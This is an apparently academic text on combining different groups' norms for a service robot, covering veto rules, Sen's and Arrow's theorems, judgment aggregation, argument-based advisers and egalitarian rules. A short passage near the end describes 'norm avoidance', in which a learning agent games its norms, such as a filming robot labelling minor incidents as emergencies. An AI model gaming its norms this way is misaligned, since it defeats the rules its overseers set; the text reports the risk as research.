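The most-restrictive rule forbids an action if any group forbids it, however many other groups want it. It therefore settles contested questions that a consensus threshold would leave to the robot's default.

Let $\bar{s}_g(a)$ be the norm strength that group $g$ assigns to action $a$, such as the mean of its members' reports. The simplest version of the rule adopts the lowest of these values:

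$s(a) = \min_{g}\, \bar{s}_g(a)$

If 19 groups report +1 and one reports -0.1, the robot gets a weak prohibition. It gets a prescription only if every group wants the action, and that prescription is only as strong as the lowest report. This rule differs from a maximin rule, which also counts what a group loses when the robot does nothing.

The rule treats groups equally whatever their size, and a group can never weaken a prohibition by objecting more strongly. But it violates neutrality, the condition in May's theorem that "film" and "don't film" be treated the same way.

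### The case for letting one group forbid

Under this rule, the robot never does anything that any group forbids. Of the rules discussed so far, only requiring consensus among all groups guarantees the same, and only if the robot does nothing by default.

The two possible mistakes also often have different consequences. A robot that wrongly refrains from filming can start next week, but if it wrongly films, someone may already have copied the recording. A designer who is unsure about the groups' norms can therefore begin with the strictest version and relax it later. *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such and Criado, 2015) takes the same precaution with shared photos, using a system that withholds a photo as long as the people in it disagree about who may see it.

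Prohibitions are also easy to obey together. Malle and colleagues point out that a prohibition rules out an action without suggesting another, while a single prescription is enough to make a robot act. A robot that stands still obeys "don't film", "don't greet" and "don't interrupt" all at once. Their planner doesn't reward compliance, because the robot could otherwise keep collecting rewards for the countless prohibitions it isn't breaking.

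### When doing nothing breaks a norm

Standing still violates no norm only if every norm is a prohibition, because doing nothing violates any norm that requires an action. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) surveys how software agents can handle conflicts in which obeying one norm means violating another. One solution is a fixed priority in which negative policies always override positive ones, or the reverse. The most-restrictive rule puts the negative ones first. This removes the contradiction from the robot's norm set, but the group that required the action still sees the robot fail to do it.

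Other systems in the survey give priority to the newer norm, the more specific norm or the norm from the higher authority. If the more specific norm takes priority, "warn people about a wet floor" could override "don't interrupt conversations", which the most-restrictive rule never allows.

The most-restrictive rule also ignores how strong the two norms are. Malle and colleagues expect a competent robot to know when it may break a moderate prohibition to follow a strong prescription, as when someone lies to save a life. The robot can make that choice only if its norm set contains both norms, but this rule has already removed the prescription.

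A group can even forbid inaction. In the household robot survey's allergy scenario, if a mean rating below the midpoint counts as a prohibition, Chinese respondents forbid interrupting the dinner and American respondents forbid doing nothing. The most-restrictive rule then permits only speaking discreetly to the owner, and without that option it would have forbidden every option.

### More groups bring more prohibitions

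If each of $k$ groups independently forbids an action with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of them forbids it is

$1-(1-p)^k$

With $p$ = 5%, this is 23% for five groups, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. A robot serving 20 groups could therefore lose almost two-thirds of its possible actions, although each group objects to only 5% of them.

Real groups are unlikely to be independent, and the number of actions left to the robot depends heavily on how much their prohibitions overlap. Suppose there are 100 possible actions and each of 20 groups forbids five. The robot can still do 95 of them if every group forbids the same five, but none if no two groups forbid the same action.

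Malle and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much groups' norms overlap. People who listed norms freely agreed less on prohibitions than on prescriptions. If groups differ in the same way, their combined list of prohibitions will grow faster than their combined list of prescriptions. Prohibitions also carried over more between places, so one group's prohibition may restrict the robot in several of them. Of the most common prohibitions, 46% appeared in only one of the eight scenes, compared with 87.5% of the prescriptions. But participants listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. They also came from a single online sample, so the study doesn't show how much separate groups would disagree.

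The way researchers ask about prohibitions could make the problem worse. In the yes-or-no task described earlier, participants accepted 68% of the prohibitions that came from other scenes. If one "yes" were enough to ban an action, a group of five people answering independently at that rate would ban it 99.7% of the time. Some of these prohibitions probably do apply in both scenes, but others could be adopted because one person answered carelessly.

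If each group decides by majority, dividing groups into smaller ones can add prohibitions but never remove one. When most members of a group forbid an action, most members of at least one of its subgroups must forbid it too. But if only 40% of a group object, the group allows the action, and the objectors could forbid it for everyone by forming their own group.

### The rule in the lobby

In the lobby example, group C forbids greetings, B and C forbid filming, and A and C forbid the warning. The most-restrictive rule therefore forbids all three actions. This matches C's report exactly, although C has only 20% of the respondents, and it matches A's and B's reports on one action each. The resulting norm set matches 47% of all answers, compared with 70% under a head-count majority.

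The ban on warnings is the hardest to defend, because A and C hardly mind the interruption and B feels strongly about the warning.

One fix is to count only prohibitions rated -0.5 or stronger. Greetings and filming remain forbidden, but the robot may now interrupt people to warn them. Adding groups also increases the number of forbidden actions more slowly. If only a fifth of prohibitions are this strong, 20 independent groups would forbid 18% of actions instead of 64%.

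However, lifting the ban doesn't determine whether the robot should give the warning. If it treats the warning as optional, a robot that is short on time will skip it. The designer needs another rule, and the result depends on which one they choose. Averaging favors the warning, because the mean strength is slightly positive, while a majority vote rejects it, because 75% of respondents oppose it.

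The cut-off also makes the result sensitive to small differences in the reports. Filming stays forbidden only because B and C reported exactly -0.5. If they had chosen the word "objectionable", which has a strength of about -0.49 on Malle's scale, the rule would no longer forbid filming.

A cut-off also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. C hardly minds the warning but could restore the ban by reporting -0.5. With the same report, the respondent-weighted mean would still be +0.015, in favour of the warning.

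Malle and colleagues suggest using a similar cut-off to decide when the robot should consult a supervisor. Below a strength of 0.5, it would do so before trading norms off against each other. A building manager could decide in advance whether minor hazards justify an interruption, but a robot that asked about each wet floor would often get the answer too late.

### People who need the robot's help

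Obeying the most restrictive norm does the most harm to people who depend on the robot. If the robot keeps quiet about a wet floor, a visitor who can see it loses nothing, but one with poor eyesight may fall. Groups that rarely need the robot can therefore forbid its help and lose little, and groups that rely on it can't outvote them, however many there are. If the people who need help are only a few individuals in each group, their needs may not be reflected in any group's norm.

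The argument that the robot can always act later is weaker for warnings and reminders. The robot can greet someone tomorrow instead of today, but a warning about a fall is useless once the person has fallen. This suggests obeying the most restrictive norm only for actions that are hard to undo, such as recording or touching people, and using a different rule for warnings and reminders.

### A veto only for those affected

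Another repair lets people veto an action only if the robot would do it to them. If the robot could tell which group someone belonged to, it could greet members of A and B and stay silent with members of C. The camera films everyone in the lobby, so it could run only when nobody from B or C was there. A warning that interrupts a conversation between a member of A and a member of B affects both people, so the member of A could still veto it.

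All of this depends on what "affected" means. Members of C might also dislike hearing the robot greet other people. If that counts as being affected, everyone who objects to an action is affected by it, and the repair changes nothing.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Personal rights can also conflict with preferences that everyone shares. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

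- It works for every possible combination of individual preferences.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher. This is the Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, whatever anyone else wants.

Suppose a care robot with one camera can watch for falls at night in Ann's room, Bea's room or neither. Each resident has the final say between a camera in her own room and no camera at all. Ann dislikes cameras, but if there has to be one, she would rather have it in her room than in Bea's, because Bea has many visitors. Bea wants the robot to watch somebody, preferably Ann, who has fallen twice.

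| | Ann | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Neither room | Ann's room |
| Second choice | Ann's room | Bea's room |
| Third choice | Bea's room | Neither room |

Under Ann's right, watching neither room ranks above watching Ann's room, and under Bea's right, watching Bea's room ranks above watching neither. To respect both rights, the robot should therefore watch Bea's room, but both women would rather it watched Ann's. Every option ranks below another, so the robot can't respect both rights and the women's shared preference.

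The paradox doesn't arise if people have only vetoes. Ann uses her right as a veto to keep the camera out of her room, but Bea uses hers to get help that Ann opposes. If both could only refuse, the robot would watch neither room. There could be no cycle, because everyone, including the person who vetoed an action, would have to prefer that action to doing nothing. University slides on the theorem, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), give a version in which each person's power works in only one direction. In that version the two powers must favour different options, whereas these vetoes all favour inaction.

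A designer can thus avoid the paradox by giving people only vetoes, but then Bea doesn't get the monitoring she wants. Protecting people who depend on the robot requires a right like Bea's right to help, which can bring the paradox back. The cycle arises because Ann and Bea also care about each other's rooms, so a designer could avoid it by counting only each person's preferences about what the robot does to them.

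Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism doesn't generally protect choices that affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this version of liberalism is an "empty box", because it would defend a person's freedom only if nobody objected. The same problem arises if a robot may give someone a spoken reminder only when no neighbour disapproves. So if being "affected" gives a person a veto or a right to help, it has to mean more than being bothered. It could mean, for example, that the robot records, touches, wakes or speaks to the person.

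### Comparing vetoes with what people accept

Photos on social media raise a similar problem, because one person's decision to share a picture affects everyone in it. Such and Criado tested how well different rules match what people would do themselves. They asked 50 participants to imagine being a particular person in each of ten photos and to choose who could see it. Participants then learned through the software that others in the photo disagreed about one possible viewer, and answered whether they would give way.

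Letting the uploader decide matched the participants' answers least often, and majority voting did slightly better. A veto rule, which withholds the photo from a viewer if anyone in it objects, did better than both. Such and Criado say this confirms that people are often willing not to share a photo if sharing it could harm someone's privacy. But they call the veto "too restrictive", because people who object sometimes don't mind much and would give way.

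Their own rule matched participants' answers most often. It estimates each person's willingness to give way, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$W = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5-I}{5+I} + \frac{5-S}{5+S}\right)$

$S$ is the sensitivity of the photo, estimated from how close a friend has to be, on a scale from 0 to 5, before the person lets them see it. $I$ is the importance of the disputed viewer, estimated from how far that viewer's closeness is from the person's usual cut-off. The rule then works as follows:

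1. If everyone is willing to give way ($W$ above 0.5), the majority decides, and the uploader breaks ties.
2. If the unwilling people are all on one side, they get their way.
3. If there are unwilling people on both sides, the viewer can't see the photo.

In the paper's example, Alice's closeness cut-off for a photo is 2, so she doesn't want Eve (1) or Frank (0) to see it. Her willingness to give way is about 0.55 for Eve and 0.43 for Frank. Bob wants both to see it, but insists only on Eve, his best friend. The rule therefore lets Eve but not Frank see the photo, while a veto would have excluded both.

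The same steps work in the lobby if a strength of 0.5 or more, in either direction, means that a group won't give way. Only C won't give way on greetings, and it opposes them. B and C both insist that the robot shouldn't film, and only B insists on the warning. The robot therefore gives the warning but doesn't greet or film, which is the same result as under the group-weighted mean. This completes the earlier repair, because a strong demand now prevails when no group strongly opposes it. But if A changed its -0.2 on the warning to -0.5, groups on both sides would refuse to give way and the robot wouldn't give the warning.

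The study is limited as evidence for robots. Its participants were volunteers who imagined the situations, and software generated the other people's objections. It measured whether one person would give way, not whether everyone in the photo accepted the result. People may also concede more to friends than to strangers in a lobby. Most importantly, people don't need a photo the way they may need a warning, so a veto only means a missed chance to share. For *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, Such, Porter and colleagues surveyed 496 uploaders and 537 co-owners of photos to find out how common and how severe real conflicts are.

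Participants in the photo experiment could respond to other people's objections, which norm surveys usually don't allow. *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) also studies this. Each of its 40 participants plays a game with three software agents and can revise their privacy choices after seeing what the others prefer. A designer could tell groups A and C how much the hazard warning matters to B, then ask them again. If both withdrew their weak objections, even the strictest version of the most-restrictive rule would allow the warning.

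## Voting and judgment aggregation over the whole norm set

Nearly all the rules so far decide one norm at a time. This works in the lobby example, where the three actions are independent. But if norms are linked, deciding them separately can produce contradictions even when every respondent's answers are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a building's designers ask people whether they accept three statements about the robot's camera:

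- $p$: The robot may record video in the lobby.
- $q$: The robot may share its recordings with management.
- $r$: Management may see recordings of the lobby.

The robot has the only camera, so $r$ is true exactly when $p$ and $q$ are both true. Three groups of equal size answer as follows, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Group | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff | 1 | 0 | 0 |
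| Visitors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each group's answers are consistent. Visitors, for example, don't want the robot to record them in the lobby, but don't mind if it shares recordings it makes elsewhere. The majority's answers are inconsistent, since they let the robot record the lobby and share its recordings with management, but forbid management to see the lobby recordings. This happens because different majorities support $p$ and $q$, and only the tenants belong to both.

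A group can't always follow its members' views on every question and keep its own views consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think there was a contract and two think the defendant's conduct would have broken one, but only one judge thinks both. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two issues separately, but not if it votes on liability directly. List and Pettit call the general problem a discursive dilemma.

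The questions can come up at different times. In another of their examples, a political party promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. People in a building could similarly approve recording one year and sharing the next, and only then discover that most of them don't want management to see the recordings.

### The theorem of List and Pettit

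Other rules have the same problem as majority voting. List and Pettit assume that at least two people answer, and that the questions include two independent statements and their conjunction, as $p$, $q$ and $r$ do. Everyone's answers are complete and logically consistent. List and Pettit prove that no aggregation rule can always return a norm set that meets the same standards while satisfying three conditions:

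- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such answers.
- Anonymity, as in May's theorem.
- Systematicity: the result on each statement depends only on people's answers to that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the rule must treat equally supported statements alike. In the example, $p$, $q$ and "not $r$" each have two supporting groups. If the rule accepts all three, its output is inconsistent. If it rejects all three, it must accept $r$, because the rule has to decide every question, but $r$ implies $p$, which it has rejected.

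The same argument works for any larger odd number of respondents, because each extra pair, one answering 111 and the other 000, adds one supporter to each of the three statements. With an even number, half the respondents can accept $r$ and half reject it, and the rule must then treat $r$ and "not $r$" alike.

Designers therefore have to give something up. They could drop universal domain if the groups' answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the visitors also opposed sharing and answered 000. The groups could then be ordered from most permissive (tenants) to least (visitors), with the supporters on every question at the permissive end. List and Pettit report that majority voting is always consistent when an odd number of people can be ordered this way, because it returns the middle person's answers, which here would be the staff's 100. So majority voting is safe if groups differ only in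 how permissive they are, which designers can check in their survey data. The original answers fail this check because no order of the three groups works for all three questions.

Another possibility is to give up anonymity and let one person decide. List and Pettit compare this person to a company director, whose decisions shareholders can overturn. A building manager could resolve contradictions only when they arise, subject to appeal, but would then be deciding exactly the questions on which the groups disagree.

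### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A robot also needs priorities between its norms for situations in which it can't obey them all. Suppose a visitor looks faint while talking to someone in the lobby. A norm of safety tells the robot to ask at once whether she needs a doctor, privacy tells it not to mention her health in front of others, and courtesy tells it not to interrupt. The three groups rank these norms differently:

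| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | Safety | Privacy | Courtesy |
| Staff | Privacy | Courtesy | Safety |
| Visitors | Courtesy | Safety | Privacy |

Tenants and visitors put safety above privacy. Tenants and staff put privacy above courtesy. Staff and visitors put courtesy above safety. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, but together they form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Whichever norm the robot puts first, two of the three groups prefer the same other norm to it.

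If voters compared two norms first and then compared the winner with the third, the third norm would always win. For example, if the first vote is between safety and privacy, safety wins and then loses to courtesy. Someone who wants privacy to come first only has to keep it out of the first vote.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. With at least three options and at least two respondents, no rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy four conditions together: it works for every combination of rankings (unrestricted domain), it respects the Pareto principle from Sen's paradox, it has no dictator (non-dictatorship), and the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

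Every method of ranking the robot's norms either violates one of these conditions or produces less than a full ranking. A law that always puts safety first violates the Pareto principle, because the robot would follow it even if everyone ranked privacy above safety. Adopting one respondent's ranking, whatever the others say, violates non-dictatorship.

Majority voting can satisfy the other conditions if designers give up unrestricted domain. With an odd number of respondents, it produces no cycle if the norms can be placed on a line and everyone likes a norm less the further it is from their favourite. Safety, privacy and courtesy have no obvious order along such a line.

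The Borda count does not satisfy independence. With three norms, it gives each norm two points for every first place and one for every second. Suppose three people rank safety first, privacy second and courtesy third, while two people rank privacy first, courtesy second and safety third. Privacy then gets seven points, safety six and courtesy two. If the designers had left courtesy out of the survey, safety would have beaten privacy by three first places to two, so the robot's choice between safety and privacy depends on whether the survey includes courtesy.

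Averaging norm strengths escapes the theorem by using more information than rankings contain, but this helps only if the strengths are comparable between groups.

A cycle is a kind of discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that any ranking can be written as answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "Does safety outrank privacy?" The three majority answers in the example contradict each other because a ranking can't be circular. Methods for resolving contradictions between norms can therefore also resolve cycles between priorities.

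### Deciding the premises first

A premise-based procedure lets people vote on some questions and derives the other answers from the results. If the designers choose $p$ and $q$ as premises, both pass and $r$ follows, so management may see the recordings. This gives up systematicity, because nobody's vote on $r$ counts, but the robot can explain its norm by pointing to two decisions that majorities support.

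List and Pettit point out that nothing marks out some statements as the natural premises. People can reason from "record" and "share" to "management may see", but also backwards, from "management may not see" to "don't share". In the example, the choice of which two questions to vote on determines which group gets everything it wants:

| Questions put to the vote | Derived answer | Norm set | Whose answers |
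|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | $r$: yes | 111 | Tenants |
| $p$ and $r$ | $q$: no | 100 | Staff |
| $q$ and $r$ | $p$: no | 010 | Visitors |

Voting on all the questions in sequence has the same effect if earlier decisions bind later ones. Dietrich and List imagine three ministers considering action against another country. Majorities believe that the country has no weapons of mass destruction, that action is right if and only if it has them, and that action is right. If the ministers vote on the weapons and the principle first, they must conclude that action is wrong. If they vote on the action and the principle first, they must conclude that the country has the weapons. Similarly, if residents first decide that the robot should film in their lobby, and then that it should film only in dangerous places, they must conclude that the lobby is dangerous without having looked at any evidence.

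A premise-based procedure can even adopt a norm that everyone opposes. List and Pettit describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three reject the purchase. But two of the three accept each premise, so the procedure results in buying the guard. This violates the requirement from the first section that a rule respect unanimity. The violation matters less when people disagree about facts and the majority is probably right, but many disagreements about robot norms aren't of that kind.

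### Choosing the closest consistent norm set

Distance-based rules compare whole norm sets, so designers don't have to choose premises. The Hamming distance between two norm sets is the number of questions on which they differ, so 111 and 100 are at distance two. The median rule selects the consistent norm set with the smallest total distance to everyone's answers. It is also called the Kemeny rule or the distance-based rule (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021, *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*).

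Only four norm sets are consistent in the example, and their distances are:

| Norm set | From tenants | From staff | From visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The contradictory majority result, 110, would have a total distance of only 3, so requiring consistency means matching one fewer of the groups' answers. The rule excludes 000 but leaves a tie between the three groups' answers. The ranking example also ends in a tie between the three groups' rankings if distance is the number of pairs of norms that two rankings order differently.

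If the groups differ in size, the largest one breaks the tie. Suppose staff make up 40% of respondents, and tenants and visitors 30% each. All three majorities remain, and so does the contradiction, but the median rule now returns 100. The staff get everything they want, although 60% of respondents disagree with them on two of the three questions.

When the majority's answers to all the questions are consistent, the median rule also returns those answers. In the original lobby example, it gives group A everything it wants, as a head-count majority would. The rule removes contradictions but does not help a permanent minority. Botan and colleagues also study rules that minimise either the greatest distance from any respondent or the differences in distance between respondents. These rules do more for people whose views are far from the majority's.

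Because the distance counts questions, the result again depends on the agenda. Suppose the survey also asks whether managers may watch videos of the lobby, which restates $r$. Opposition to $r$ now counts twice. The total distance of the tenants' answers rises to 6, while those of the staff's and visitors' answers rise only to 5, so the tenants drop out of the tie. A designer could cause this by accident by asking more detailed questions about one topic than about another.

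### How high a threshold has to be

A consensus threshold avoids contradictions if it is high enough, and Dietrich and List work out how high that is. It depends on the minimal contradictions among the questions. These are sets of statements that can't all be true, but become consistent if any one of them is removed. The statements $p$, $q$ and "not $r$" form a minimal contradiction of size three. If the largest minimal contradiction has $k$ statements, a threshold that is the same for every statement guarantees consistency exactly when

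$q^* > \frac{k-1}{k}$

where $q^*$ is the share of respondents a statement needs. With $k = 3$, each norm needs more than two-thirds.

This follows from counting the people who disagree. Suppose 100 people answer, each statement needs 67 supporters to pass, and $p$, $q$ and "not $r$" all pass. At most 33 people reject each statement, so at most 99 people reject any of them. At least one person must therefore accept all three, which contradicts the rule's assumption that each person's answers are consistent. In general, fewer than $n/k$ of the $n$ respondents reject each of the $k$ statements, so there are fewer than $n$ rejections in total and at least one respondent must accept every statement.

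The argument fails at exactly two-thirds. In the example, visitors reject $p$, staff reject $q$ and tenants reject "not $r$", so nobody accepts all three. A rule that requires at least two-thirds would adopt all three statements, which together form a contradiction. A rule that requires more than two-thirds adopts none of them, and the robot uses its default. If each group has one vote, more than two-thirds of three groups means all three.

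List and Pettit had described a stricter threshold, in which $k$ is the total number of questions. For a survey of 30 questions, it requires more than 96.7% agreement. Dietrich and List's threshold stays at two-thirds if no minimal contradiction contains more than three statements. For rankings, however, a cycle can include every option, so ruling out cycles among ten norms requires majorities of more than 90%. Dietrich and List note that researchers had found this result for rankings in the 1970s.

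Such a threshold also limits an agenda setter's power. If people vote on the norms in sequence and each norm needs more than $(k-1)/k$ support, changing the order can never turn a yes into a no, but it can still determine whether the robot gets an answer.

Requiring more than two-thirds support can leave gaps in the set of norms. Suppose 50 people answer 111, 25 answer 100 and 25 answer 010. Recording and sharing each pass with 75% support, but only half accept that management may see the recordings ($r$), so the robot has no norm on that. Designers could add whatever follows from the adopted norms, which never creates a contradiction at this threshold, but they would then be adopting $r$ with only 50% support.

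The threshold can also differ between statements. Dietrich and List show that the thresholds in each minimal contradiction of $k$ statements, as shares of the respondents, must add up to more than $k-1$. A designer who cares about privacy could require more than 75% support for permission to record and for permission to share, and more than half for every other statement, including "not $r$". If recording and sharing both pass, fewer than 25% of people oppose each, so more than half accept both. The ban on management seeing the recordings can't also pass.

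This rule can still leave questions open, for example if 60% want the robot to record. Designers may want thresholds that always answer every question without contradiction. On this agenda, Dietrich and List's conditions allow only one such set of thresholds. Each permission needs unanimous support, so a single objection prohibits the action. This is the most-restrictive rule applied to individuals. In the example it returns 000, which the median rule ranks last.

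### Who gains from the choice of questions

Leaving a question out of the survey can affect the outcome as much as the answers do. If nobody asks about $r$, majority voting permits both recording and sharing without any visible contradiction. Management then sees the recordings, although two of the three groups oppose this. The tenants benefit if the survey asks only what the robot may do, and the other two groups benefit if it also asks what will happen to the recordings.

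Adding questions can also prevent norms from passing. Suppose the designers add a question about whether the robot may store its recordings, and management can see them only if the robot may record, store and share. The largest minimal contradiction now has four statements, so the threshold rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. A permission to record with 70% support would have passed before but now fails, which benefits whichever group likes the default.

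As a precaution, designers could take proposed questions from every group and fix the list before anyone sees the answers. They could also run the same reports through several sets of premises. The choice of premises matters only if the results differ. They do here, so the groups at least know that the reports alone don't settle the question.

### The Jiminy advisor

Researchers in machine ethics have proposed settling conflicts by weighing reasons instead of counting votes. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an adviser for autonomous systems that contains a software representative for each stakeholder. If the stakeholders all find some action ethical, the system takes it. Otherwise, the representatives put forward arguments, and the system works out which arguments can be accepted together.

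Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The arguments are:

- The family's norms say that the parents should know about bad behaviour, and that the police need not be involved if they do.
- The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- The law's norms say that the smoking is illegal and that the police should know about illegal behaviour.
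- The teenager objects that smoking for medical reasons isn't illegal.
- The house has observed that the smoking is recreational.

The system treats the arguments as a network in which some attack others. It looks for the largest sets whose members don't attack each other and that counterattack any outside argument that attacks them. The observation defeats the teenager's objection, and two sets remain. Both contain the observation. One also contains the legal argument for calling the police, and the other contains the family's and the manufacturer's arguments against calling them.

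The system chooses between them by comparing the moral values behind the arguments. Liao and colleagues rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Under one of their two methods of comparison, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high. With a strict ranking, the set with the single highest value wins. Because legality comes first, the house calls the police. If responsibility came first, it would tell only the parents. The number of stakeholders on each side makes no difference, and Liao and colleagues leave counting them to future work.

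The advantage of this design is that the house can explain that it called the police because the law required it and the medical exception didn't apply. A majority vote among the three stakeholders would have ignored whether the smoking was medical, and the house would not have called the police.

But the ranking of values decides the hardest part, and Liao and colleagues assume that somebody supplies it. They expect certification authorities to do so, or users if the system isn't critical. If several groups have to agree on the ranking, Arrow's theorem applies again, and their majorities may form a cycle like the one over safety, privacy and courtesy. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that a stakeholder who enters norms after seeing everyone else's could have an unfair advantage, and they suggest that social choice theory could help with this.

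Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) present a later version of the system in *The Jiminy Advisor*. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) builds on this work but argues that argument-based reasoning often works poorly in large environments where the consequences of actions are uncertain. His system therefore combines it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The argument-based part determines whether the agent has broken a norm, and the agent learns to avoid violations.

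He also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms. Exceptions may make this easier. For instance, a robot that is allowed to film only in emergencies could learn to treat minor incidents as emergencies.

### Merging rules by adding exceptions

Narrowing one rule slightly can resolve some contradictions. In *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022) assume that stakeholders often state their rules too broadly and would accept exceptions. In their example, a police robot in a supermarket finds a child smoking where it is forbidden. One stakeholder wants the robot to call the police about any illegal activity. Another wants it to alert the parents if a child is responsible, and they agree that it shouldn't do both. The algorithm changes the first rule so that the robot calls the police only about adults. This follows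 the legal principle that a specific law overrides a general one.

The merged rules must satisfy six requirements. They must be coherent, and if the original rules were already coherent together, the merge must leave them unchanged. Every merged rule must come from some stakeholder's rule, and each original rule must survive, at least in a narrower form. No merged rule may directly oppose what a stakeholder asked for. Merged rules also may not include irrelevant conditions, such as requiring the robot's battery to be low before it calls the police.

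Ozaki and colleagues prove that such a common ground always exists, and that a computer can find it efficiently, if the rules satisfy three conditions. No rule may follow from the others, the rules must not form a loop in which each triggers the next, and each clash must have an exception that can resolve it. If any one of these conditions fails, there may be no common ground.

The last condition excludes the lobby's disputes. If group A says "greet people" and group C says "don't greet people", the rules are equally general, so neither can be an exception to the other. The method could help if C objected only to greetings during phone calls. The robot would then follow C's rule during calls and A's rule otherwise, without anyone having to count the members of either group. But the method favors whoever writes the most specific rules, so a group that listed a separate objection for each time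 of day could gradually remove most of A's rule.

### Voting rules inside trained models

A developer who trains a model on people's judgments uses an aggregation rule, even if no one chose it. Language models often learn from comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses. The developer pools these comparisons and fits a single score for each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the standard method ranks responses as the Borda count would. If the developer first replaces conflicting comparisons of the same two responses with the majority answer, the method instead ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the cycle over safety, privacy and courtesy, this rule produces a three-way tie.

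The Borda count's sensitivity to other options also carries over. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. A robot that learned norms from such comparisons could therefore rank two actions differently depending on which other actions the developer included.

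## Protecting the group that fares worst

Under several of the rules described so far, the same people can lose on most questions. In the lobby, for example, group A gets everything it wants under a head-count majority, the median of all reports and the median rule. Egalitarian rules instead evaluate a norm set by how it treats whoever fares worst under it.

The argument for such rules is strongest when people can't avoid the robot. A tenant who dislikes the lobby robot's norms still has to cross the lobby every day and live with the whole set. If nearly all of the norms go against her preferences, it doesn't help her that most of her neighbours got the ones they wanted, and she has little reason to put up with the robot.

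The philosopher John Rawls defended a general version of this view. He asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi made the same assumption but concluded that people would maximise the benefit they could expect on average.

Suppose somebody knows how large the groups in the lobby are but not which one she belongs to. Under a head-count majority, she would get 2.1 of her three preferred answers on average, but she has a 45% chance of getting only one. If the robot instead greets people but neither films nor warns them, she is certain to get two. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the majority's norms because their average is 0.1 higher, while Rawls's favours the compromise because its worst outcome is better. *Beyond Preferences in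 AI Alignment* (2024) argues that non-utilitarian rules may often work better in practice, even for people who share Harsanyi's ideal of adding up utilities.

### MaxHam and MaxEq

Botan and colleagues express the egalitarian view as two different properties. They measure how badly a person does by the Hamming distance between the result and that person's answers. The maximin property requires the greatest distance from anyone to be as small as possible. The equity property requires the gap between the people who do worst and best to be as small as possible. Each property has its own rule:

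$\text{MaxHam} = \arg\min_{X} \max_{i} H(J_i, X)$

$\text{MaxEq} = \arg\min_{X} \max_{i,j} |H(J_i, X) - H(J_j, X)|$

Here $J_i$ is person $i$'s set of answers, $H$ is the Hamming distance and $X$ can be any consistent norm set.

A student union buying paintings for its office illustrates the maximin property. Even if most members love pop art, the president should avoid paintings that would make a few members detest the office. The equity property suits a kindergarten teacher who wants to prevent envy over new toys, even if she ends up with toys that none of the children really like.

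In the lobby, let each group submit one set of answers, in the order greet, film, warn. Group A answers 110, B answers 101 and C answers 000. The eight possible norm sets then compare as follows:

| Norm set | Distance from A | From B | From C | Greatest distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
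| 000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 001 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

MaxHam returns 100, so the robot greets people but doesn't film or warn them. This result differs from each group's answers on one question. A majority vote among the groups gives the same result here, but MaxHam doesn't count supporters. Unlike the most-restrictive rule, it doesn't match group C's answers on every question.

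A good compromise isn't always available. In the previous section's camera example, where the norms were linked, MaxHam leaves the answers of tenants, staff and visitors tied, and MaxEq rules out none of the four consistent norm sets.

### Levelling down

MaxEq ranks 100 and 011 the same in the lobby, because both treat the groups equally. Yet every group gets two of its answers under 100 and only one under 011. This is the levelling-down objection to equality, that a rule based only on the gaps between groups gives no reason to prefer an outcome in which everyone does better.

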